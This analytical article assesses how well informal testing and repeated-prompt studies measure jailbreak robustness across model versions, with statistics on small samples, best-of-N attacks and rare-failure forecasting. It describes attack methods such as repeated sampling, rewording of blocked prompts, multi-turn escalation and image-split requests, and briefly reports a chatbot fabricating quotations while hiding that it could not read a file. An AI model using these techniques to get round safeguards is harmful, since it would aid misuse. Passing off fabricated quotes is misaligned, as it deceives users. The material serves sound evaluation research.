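| The user who complained | A "thinking" model | Several quotations, nearly all invented according to the user |
| A defender of the models | Free version | An immediate reply that the file was unreadable |
| The same person | Paid version, model chosen automatically | One short genuine quotation, then a reply that the file was unreadable |
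| The same person | Paid version, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Two short genuine quotations, taken from a copy of the article on the web, with no warning about the file |
| An OpenAI employee | GPT-5.1 Thinking and the Codex programming tool | Quotations that the employee did not check |

The defender's attempts did not reproduce the string of inventions, but this doesn't refute the complaint, since the user had a transcript and each person seems to have tried each setting only once or twice. The attempts did show a milder fault. The thinking model's answers never mentioned that it couldn't read the file, and the OpenAI employee agreed that they should have. Oddly, the free version gave the most candid answer, so anyone who had tried only that version would have seen little reason for the complaint.

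The two sides never agreed on what the made-up quotations meant. The original user thought ChatGPT had shaped them to look like what the user wanted. Another reader replied that any made-up answer to a request for quotations will look like quotations, just as a made-up weather report will look like a real one. More attempts with the same PDF would not have settled the disagreement.

### Experiments on testing by feel

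Researchers have recently begun to study informal user testing directly. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all technical. Of these, 82% had tested models by feel, usually on tasks from their own work, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores had led them to expect.

The team then tested how much a tester's phrasing matters. They rewrote standard programming problems to suit four imaginary users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in only 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 8% after neutral rewording, but in 94% when the problems were rewritten to sound like a beginner's. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1 won easily on both the original and rewritten problems. If real users behave similarly,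 two people can honestly rank the same two models in opposite orders because they phrase their requests differently. This is uncertain because a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten problems.

What people have heard about a model also affects how they rate it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models and a page describing it. For a third of them the page described a better model than the one they got, and for another third a worse one. Before starting, the first group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average and the second at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of the work depended on the real model and not on the description. How people's opinions shifted was predicted by whether the model had met their expectations, not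 by the quality of the work.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a related effect among 365 people who could choose between a large model and a small energy-saving one. Those who chose the small model reported lower quality and satisfaction, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. Neither experiment asked about safety. But when Anthropic introduces a model as its best-aligned so far, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, users have read that description before they use the model.

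The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), used votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Some of the models stayed on the site for months without changing, and the study analysed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

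Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, because the rise was only a little slower, at 1.30 points a month, for easy one-message prompts in English. Returning voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Voters could still tell the models apart. Among those who picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won about as often in August as in January, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The most likely explanation is that better models elsewhere had raised people's expectations, although the data can't show which other models each voter had used.

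This makes it hard to detect a slow trend from users' verdicts on one model at a time. A company tracking 18 of these unchanged models separately would have concluded that 17 were getting worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu could remove most of the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models over the same months, but an individual user has no such comparison.

If users' standards for safety rise as their standards for quality do, they judge each new version more strictly, and this bias should, if anything, make safety gains look smaller than they are. Nobody has tested whether safety standards rise this way. The side-by-side votes stayed steady, which suggests that a user will learn more by giving the old and new versions the same request on the same day than by relying on memory.

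### Why attacks are different

Nearly all of this evidence is about the quality of answers. The main exception is the GPT-4o update, but even there the problem was how the model treated ordinary users, whereas the safety tests that could have stopped the launch mostly covered malicious users.

The 2023 study did include a little evidence on misuse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put 100 sensitive questions to each version and then repeated them with a popular public jailbreak:

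| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered when asked plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 users who thought ChatGPT had become stricter that spring were right, as were GPT-3.5 users who thought it had become slightly looser. Neither group would have learned how well the models resisted any other attack.

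A model's safety-relevant behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Users are less likely to report a loss of robustness than bad code. People found the Claude bugs because many programmers needed working code and complained when they didn't get it. If a bug had made Claude easier to jailbreak, those programmers would have kept working as usual, and the people most likely to notice would have had good reason not to report it.

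## What a small number of trials can establish

Even people who test for a loss of robustness rarely send more than a few dozen harmful requests. If the model refuses them all, the result still limits how weak its safeguards could be, and that limit can be calculated with a line of algebra. A failure here means that the model provides the harmful help requested.

### A run with no failures

Let *p* be the chance of a failure on one attempt. The safeguards then hold with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, they hold on all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would give a clean run only a 5% chance:

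(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Once *n* reaches 20 or so, 3/*n* is close enough, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Twenty refusals in a row make it hard to believe that a model fails one time in five, since such a model would refuse all 20 times only about 1% of the time. They don't rule out a failure rate of one in ten, which would produce the same result 12% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14%, but the probability that the true rate is below 14% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

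The calculation assumes that the tester picks attempts at random from the attacks that matter, that the attempts are independent, and that the tester recognises every failure. Informal testing usually violates all three assumptions. For example, twenty rewordings of one request are closer to one independent attempt than to twenty. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to about 28%.

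The bound also applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. Anthropic's outside partner tried 30 public techniques on Claude Fable 5, and none worked. Even if the partner had picked them at random, the result would support an upper bound of 9.5% only on the share of public techniques that work for the kind of request tested. It would not support any bound for unpublished techniques.

### Comparing two versions

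For realistic failure rates, take those that Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, obtained from 15,652 automated attempts on each of three successive Anthropic models. If a tester made 20 random attempts of the same kind on each, the results would look like this:

| Model | Measured failure rate | Failures to expect in 20 attempts | Chance of seeing none |
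|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 1.2 | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.5 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 1.6 | 18% |

Nearly one tester in five would find no failures in Fable 5.1, which had the highest failure rate, while about four in ten would find at least one in Fable 5, which had the lowest. An attempt in Franco's study was often an automated search involving several prompts, so a hobbyist typing 20 messages would probably find even fewer failures.

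Suppose one person makes 20 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 20 on Fable 5, and prefers whichever fails less often. Fable 5's true failure rate is less than half that of Opus 4.8. The tester will rank the models correctly about 51% of the time. The counts will tie 32% of the time, often at zero, and Fable 5 will look worse the remaining 17% of the time.

How many attempts would be enough? Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of a test. They commonly aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of announcing a difference where there is none. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of attempts needed on each model is roughly

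*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 this comes to 7.85 × 0.0807 ÷ 0.000924, or about 690 attempts per model. Telling Fable 5 from Fable 5.1 would take only about 270, because their rates are further apart, and telling Opus 4.8 from Fable 5.1 about 1,720.

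With 20 attempts per model, a tester would need to see about five failures from Opus 4.8 and none from Fable 5 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At the measured rates, that would happen about three times in a thousand.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that both models face the same mix of requests and attacks, and that their responses are judged equally well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that also covers paired tests, which send the same requests to both models and compare the results request by request. Pairing reduces noise if the models tend to have trouble with the same requests. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts both the variance and the number of questions needed by a third. Franco's three models tended to fail on different kinds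 of request, so pairing would probably help less there.

Researchers, too, still often publish evaluation results without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models. On a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a gap of two percentage points is often just noise.

### An attacker who keeps trying

By the same algebra, the safeguards hold on all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At Fable 5's rate of 2.72%, an attacker who draws each new attempt from Franco's mix has an even chance of at least one success after about 25 attempts, and a 95% chance after about 109. That success could be on any subject, however. For someone who wants help with one particular project, the chance depends on the failure rate for that request, which could be far lower or far higher than the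 average.

Repeating a request can get a harmful answer from a model that refused it the first time, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, without a jailbreak. The model refused every request when asked once. They then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, and a judge model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand gave a share of about 42%.

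Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect on a different set of 160 requests. Llama 2-7B complied with 83% of them after 50 repeats at a high randomness setting, whereas an earlier study measured 31% from single tries. Many of those requests were not clearly harmful. Still, the best elaborate jailbreak in the earlier study reached 88% with about as many tries, so much of its apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

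Both results concern an old model with no safeguards outside the model itself. Repeating a request should help less against a separate classifier that screens requests, since it will tend to give the same result each time. A company can also ban an account that sends the same forbidden request 100 times.

Repeating requests also multiplies a judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. With 50 replies to each request, about 39.5% of the requests would count as broken even if none were. Counting anything short of a refusal as a success carries the same risk. When Nguyen and colleagues scored their 100 repeats that way, all 50 requests counted as broken, and some of the replies were incoherent.

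The formula also assumes a single value of *p*, but real requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. Suppose each attempt at any request has a 1% chance of succeeding against model A, while 2% of requests always succeed against model B and the rest never do. Someone who tries each request once will measure a success rate of 1% for A and 2% for B, and will call A safer. After 100 tries per request, 63% of requests will have succeeded at least once against A, but still only 2% against B. Which model is safer depends on how persistent the attacker is, and a casual tester learns only about attackers who try each request once.

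Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a reversal like this between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Randomly altering letters in the request worked less often on the first try than a trained attack model did, but had overtaken it by 15 tries. They also worked out how to predict the effect of many tries from fewer. If the chance of success varies across requests according to a common bell- or U-shaped family of curves (the Beta distribution), then the share of requests still unbroken shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

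unbroken after *N* tries ≈ unbroken after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

Researchers fitted the constant *α* to 100 tries per request and predicted the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 tries. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The average error was 12 points when they instead used each request's observed success rate as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *k* is the number of tries. This was mostly because a request that was never broken in the first 100 tries has an observed rate of zero, so the formula gives it no chance of being broken later.

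### Failures too rare to meet in testing

If a failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, a thousand careful attempts would miss it about 90% of the time. A product that handles 100,000 conversations of the same kind each day would produce about ten such failures a day. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people now use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards. Whether this matters depends on the harm. One rude reply in 10,000 is a nuisance, but even a single usable set of instructions for a nerve agent may be unacceptable.

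Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before they happened. They observed that a refusal contains more information than it seems to, because a request that the model refused today may still have, say, a one-in-500 chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the request's elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

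1. Take a test set of perhaps 1,000 requests and estimate the elicitation probability of each, either by asking many times or by reading the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Near the extreme, the points tend to fall on a straight line.
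4. Extend the line to the rarer requests that a larger deployment will include.

A test of 1,000 requests shows how the probability rises from the top 1% of requests to the top 0.1%. The line then gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, the sort of request that turns up about once in 100,000. To get the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, Jones and colleagues combine the requests' separate probabilities:

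1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the formula for repeated attempts with a different *p* for each request. The total can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed.

They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous request, 72% of forecasts were that close over a range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the typical request. A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it can usually distinguish a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-billion one.

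Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while real deployments handle billions of requests. They also assumed that requests in deployment would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses the statistics of extremes to predict average and worst-case harm on requests outside the test set. OpenAI simulates deployment by running its models on prompts that resemble real use to estimate how often they misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method gives less precise estimates for rarer events.

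A forecaster can extend the line to cover more requests to the same model, but not to cover the next model, which needs a new test set and a new line. Most informal testers record only that the model refused, but they could easily borrow one part of the method by sending the most promising requests 50 times each and writing down how often they work.

### Errors that more attempts do not remove

The errors discussed so far come from chance and shrink as the number of attempts grows. Other errors stay the same size regardless, and some bias the apparent trend in a predictable direction.

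Reusing old prompts makes new versions look safer. The developer may have trained against those prompts, but even without that training they would tend to fail more often, because testers save the prompts that worked and some of those worked by luck. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts on the old version, each with a 10% chance of working, and saves the ten that work. On a new version that is exactly as easy to break, about one of those ten will work. The tester sees a 90% drop caused entirely by the way the prompts were selected. Real prompts differ in quality, so the real effect is smaller, but it is in the same direction. Rerunning the saved prompts on the old version, on the same day as the new one, would reveal the effect.

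A jailbreak prompt may also be too specific to the old version. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 open-weight models and 33 types of jailbreak. They found that a jailbreak's strength against one model best predicted its success against another when the two models represented ordinary prompts similarly. If a successor works differently inside, old jailbreaks may fail on it for that reason alone, and an attacker who writes new ones may do just as well as before.

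Testers' growing skill has the opposite effect, since it hides real improvement and can even make it look like decline. Automated attackers improve too. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may explain part of Fable 5.1's higher rate.

People mostly publish successes, which makes the improvement between versions look smaller than it is. Suppose that 1,000 hobbyists attack each version, and that better safeguards cut each hobbyist's chance of success from 5% to 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is still over 99%. Both versions will therefore get a post announcing that someone broke them within days, and a reader of the posts will see no progress despite the tenfold improvement. Many such posts, like Pliny's about Fable 5, also include nothing that others can rerun. Confidential bounty programmes have the opposite effect if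 more researchers join them over time, because the public record will then improve faster than the models do.

Shared sources can make a model seem safer or less safe, depending on which impression spreads first, and they make that impression look better supported than it is. Miller describes a similar problem in benchmarks, where many questions may concern the same passage of text. If the answers within such a group always agree, the group counts as one observation. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error, so the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. Reports about a model can overlap in the same way when their writers have all read the same viral thread. By a standard formula, 20 reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9 independent reports.

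The best attackers may also be keeping quiet on purpose. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post from July 2026, argues that a strong jailbreak is an asset that loses value with use, because use helps the developer find and patch it. Models are becoming more useful for crime, so an attacker may do better to save the jailbreak for a later one. The post makes the trade-off precise with a small model. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, while each doubling of AI capability, which takes *τ* months, adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

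*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

which is highest at Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at zero if that is negative. For *τ* the post uses 4.3 months, the time in which, by the research group METR's measurements, the length of task that AI agents can complete has been doubling. At that pace, waiting pays whenever a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of a year, the best plan is to wait about 13 months, and the expected value is then about 1.9 times what the attacker would get today.

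These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The value of misuse might level off, or it might grow faster than the model allows. An attacker who can use a jailbreak many times without being noticed has little reason to wait. The post describes it as reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile software flaws, but offers no direct evidence. It cites an estimate that software flaws survive for a median of about five years before anyone discloses them. Jailbreaks could well last for much less time where companies retrain their classifiers often.

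If attackers are holding back methods, as the argument claims, safeguards look stronger than they are. The effect on the trend depends on whether the share they hold back grows. If it stays the same for every version, all versions look too safe, but the comparison between them is still fair. If attackers hold back more as they come to expect better models, robustness will seem to rise from version to version. It will then seem to collapse when a model arrives that they consider worth using those methods on, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier public record.

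### How far one report should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that a new version is more robust, then reads that it "seemed harder to break". Suppose also that a tester would report this with probability 0.8 if the improvement is real and 0.5 if it isn't. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The second is as high as 0.5 because stale prompts, small samples and the developer's publicity can all create the same impression without any improvement.

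The forecaster starts at even odds, and the report multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The probability rises modestly, from 50% to 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 62%.

Twenty such reports multiply the odds that the model improved by about 12,000 (1.6 to the 20th power) only if, once we know whether the model improved, each report is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all 20 testers pasted in the same famous jailbreak, and that the developer had blocked it with probability 0.8 if the model improved and 0.5 if it didn't. Then either all 20 testers find the model harder to break or none of them does. The chance of 20 favourable reports is 0.8 if the model improved and 0.5 if it didn't, the same as for a single report, so all 20 together multiply the odds by only 1.6.

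| Where twenty favourable reports come from | Odds multiply by | Probability of real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent tests | about 12,000 | 99.99% |
| Four independent sources, each repeated by five people | 6.6 | 87% |
| One shared source | 1.6 | 62% |

Even independent reports can mislead if some testers stay silent. With the same inputs, each tester who notices no difference multiplies the odds of improvement by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose that 20 people test the new version independently, 13 post that it seemed harder to break, and the other seven notice nothing and post nothing. We would expect ten favourable impressions without any improvement and 16 with it, and 13 is halfway between. The 20 results lower the probability of improvement slightly, from 50% to 42%. A reader who sees the 13 posts and doesn't know about the other seven testers will calculate 99.8%.

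## The same prompts rerun on successive versions

A researcher who sends the same prompts to both versions and counts every reply avoids the problem of the silent testers. The researcher chooses a set of harmful questions, wraps each one in the same jailbreaks, sends them all to the old and new models, and compares the attack success rates under a single scoring rule. Because the prompts are fixed, the requests can't get harder between the two measurements, and the researcher doesn't have to remember how the old version behaved.

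However, this design doesn't stop developers from training against published jailbreaks. One of the earliest such studies seems to have detected a company doing something similar.

### The jailbreaks that stopped working in November 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over the previous year. They sorted these into 131 groups of similar prompts, then tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups and 129 from the others. They tested the prompts with questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware to legal advice. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply answered the question, not if it just described the subject in general terms.

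The team ran the prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT:

| Success rate | 1 March | 13 June | 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked plainly | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Large groups: average prompt | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Large groups: best prompt | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Smaller groups: average prompt | 64.4% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| Smaller groups: best prompt | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |

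GPT-3.5's responses barely changed between March and June. By November, well-known jailbreaks worked far less often, so a hobbyist who retried a saved one would have thought the model much safer. But the model still answered as many direct questions as before. Asking a question directly now worked four times as often as putting it inside a well-known jailbreak.

Many of the plain questions that GPT-3.5 answered were hardly dangerous. In March, it answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying and 5% of those about illegal activity. Even so, if OpenAI had made the model more careful about the subjects themselves, the figures in the first row should probably have fallen too.

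Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as a request to add one and one, inside the prompts that no longer worked. The November snapshot refused those as well, apparently because of the jailbreak's wording rather than the question inside it. The team suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

Light automatic rewording raised the average success rate of the large groups' prompts from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and raised the best prompt's rate to as much as 86%. Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

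The rate for the reworded prompts stayed below June's 67%, so the safeguard may have covered more than the exact wording. But rewording can also make a prompt less effective, and only testing the reworded prompts on the June snapshot would distinguish the two explanations. Blocking famous prompts has some value either way, since many would-be misusers will copy a prompt from a website and give up when it fails.

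### Longer histories

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated a range of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Their list of 160 questions is the one that Chouldechova and colleagues found to include many harmless questions. On GPT-3.5, all but one of the attacks became less effective with an update on 16 February 2024. Jailbreaks written by people lost most of their effectiveness, as did most attacks that disguise a question by encoding or translating it. The effectiveness of three automated methods that generate and revise their own prompts stayed fairly steady.

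The decline happened in a single step, when OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024, so the fortnightly series is mostly a comparison of two models. On GPT-4, success rates barely changed, apart from small declines for two attacks. But the name "GPT-4" pointed to a snapshot from June 2023, so the model may have changed little or not at all. The GPT-4 results are more useful as a check on the method, because they suggest that success rates don't vary much when the model stays the same.

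*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader history and has since been expanded to include newer models. It compares snapshots of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and several generations of Llama and Qwen, the open-weight families from Meta and Alibaba. It tests them with jailbreaks, text slightly altered to make a model misclassify it, and false answers that the model has to tell apart from true ones.

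The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 again resisted jailbreaks best, but it was the worst of the three snapshots at classification. When asked to label unaltered sentences as positive or negative, it scored 19%, compared with 87% for the June snapshot and 74% for the January 2024 one. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. The November snapshot often ignored the required answer format, so most of its low score was probably due to a failure to follow instructions. The January snapshot followed instructions better but resisted jailbreaks less well, contrary to what the improvement from June to November would have suggested.

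Results for the other families were mixed:

- Among four GPT-4 snapshots, the one from January 2024 held up best against all three jailbreak methods. Its successor in April did worst of the four against one of them.
- The newest of three GPT-4o snapshots generally resisted jailbreaks better than the earlier ones.
- In Qwen's 32-billion-parameter line, the newest model refused the most plain harmful questions but gave way to optimised jailbreaks more often than its predecessors. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented Heron models.

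Liu and colleagues suspected that safety work on GPT-3.5 had damaged its other abilities. They couldn't examine OpenAI's training, so they trained a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples and repeated the tests. Its refusal rate rose from 16% to 91% under one jailbreak method and from 14% to 44% under another. Its accuracy at labelling sentences fell from 84% to 52%, although the model improved slightly on two tasks it had almost always failed. The experiment shows that a company can produce a large gain on jailbreak tests with fairly little effort, and that the gain can vary widely between attacks.

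These jailbreak methods revise their prompts as they go, so the study held the methods fixed and let the wording vary. The study is also not fully independent of the other two. All three come from overlapping teams at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute. Liu and colleagues used the same questions and scoring instructions as Chu and colleagues, so a flaw in the question list would affect both studies.

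### Two studies from 2026 with opposite results

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 60 harmful questions with 11 published jailbreak methods and tested the resulting 660 prompts on 12 GPT and Llama models. The jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within each family. The team also noticed that jailbreaks sometimes failed on small models only because those models couldn't follow the complicated instructions. Newer models tend to follow instructions better, which should have made the attacks more successful, so the decline is slightly stronger evidence of improved safety than it first appears.

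Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found that attacks succeeded more often on newer models from two leading companies than on their predecessors. The three work at Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI. They had 26 professional red-teamers write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half as text alone and half with the same requests partly in an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to the four successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of the replies. By their count, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on GPT-4o and 27% on GPT-5, and 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates fell for Mistral's Pixtral and Alibaba's Qwen models, which had started much higher.

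The studies differ in the age of their attacks. Huang and colleagues used methods that developers had had time to study, and prepared the prompts using two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini. Chu and colleagues had measured how much less effective jailbreaks can be on models they weren't prepared for, using prompts that an automated method built to break Vicuna, an open-weight model. The method succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, but its prompts averaged 51% on seven other models, which already answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly. Some of the decline on newer GPT and Llama models could therefore be due to those models becoming less similar to the two used to prepare the prompts. Ford and colleagues' red-teamers wrote original prompts, but relied on familiar strategies such as role play.

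The studies also count different things. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer to the harmful question. Ford and colleagues seem to count any rating above "not at all harmful", including "mildly harmful", which their scale defines as having a negligible impact. Their published ratings make it possible to move the threshold:

| Share of ratings | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Very or extremely harmful |
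|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o in the first column and better in the other two, because it gave more slightly harmful replies and fewer seriously harmful ones. The last column matters most to someone worried about severe misuse, and there the GPT result agrees with Huang and colleagues. Claude got worse at every threshold, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it. So for GPT, the only family both studies cover, most of the contradiction comes from their different definitions of success.

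A change in how GPT models decline requests probably explains some of this. Raters recorded a flat refusal in 63% of their judgements of GPT-4o but only 0.4% of those of GPT-5. OpenAI had begun training its models to give as much help as its safety policy allowed, rather than simply to comply or refuse. It calls this approach safe-completions. A long, careful answer gives raters more to object to than a flat refusal, which can hardly be harmful.

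The results also depend on the type of prompt. The success rate fell slightly with text alone, from 30% on GPT-4o to 26% on GPT-5, but tripled with images, from 9% to 27%. A hobbyist who tested only with text would have seen a small improvement and missed the serious decline with images.

The upward trends are less certain partly because different panels rated the two generations, 17 people for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, and a stricter second panel could have raised the scores. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the second panel gave Pixtral and Qwen lower scores than their predecessors had received. Still, raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, and most of the GPT and Claude increases fall in that range. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which seems to cover only the older models, reports that raters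 agreed less about Claude Sonnet 3.5 than about the others, probably because it refused so often. Asking the second panel to rate some of the older replies would have shown how much its standards differed from the first panel's.

The paper also gives two sets of figures for the older models. Its main text puts GPT-4o's success rate at 4% to 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5's below 3%, well under the rates in the appendix. The size of the change depends on which set is used, though the direction does not.

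Chance is a less likely explanation. The 82,256 ratings cover only 5,808 replies, 726 from each model, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of ratings. But a rise from 19% to 27% on 726 prompts is about 3.6 standard errors, or about 2.6 if each text prompt and its image version count as one observation.

### GPT-5 and its two predecessors

GPT-5's release in August 2025 shows how much such comparisons depend on the setup. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests. GPT-5 was really two main models, a fast one and one that reasons at length before answering, and OpenAI compared each with its own predecessor. The failure rates were:

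| Subject | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Violence | 4.5% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

OpenAI described GPT-5's fast model as close to parity with GPT-4o and its reasoning model as generally on par with o3. The reasoning model failed less often than o3 on every subject, but both rates were very low. Its improvement is much larger when it is compared with GPT-4o instead. In ChatGPT, an automatic router chose which of the two GPT-5 models answered, so a user moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 might have got a model that failed about as often as before on questions about non-violent crime, or one that failed a twelfth as often.

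Results were also mixed in a separate OpenAI test made to resemble real conversations. The fast model was significantly better than GPT-4o at handling requests for illicit help, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the new failures on sexual content to be of low severity.

Security companies reported much worse results. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release. NeuralTrust and Tenable both described short conversations that gradually led the model towards instructions for an incendiary weapon. OpenAI's test inserted known jailbreaks into single requests, so it would not have covered attacks spread over several messages. A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and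 gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6%.

SPLX's score of 13.6% was for GPT-5 without any safety instructions in its system prompt. With a basic set, the score rose to 57.1%. SC Media gives no SPLX score for GPT-4o, so it's unclear from the 13.6% whether GPT-5 was better or worse than the model it replaced.

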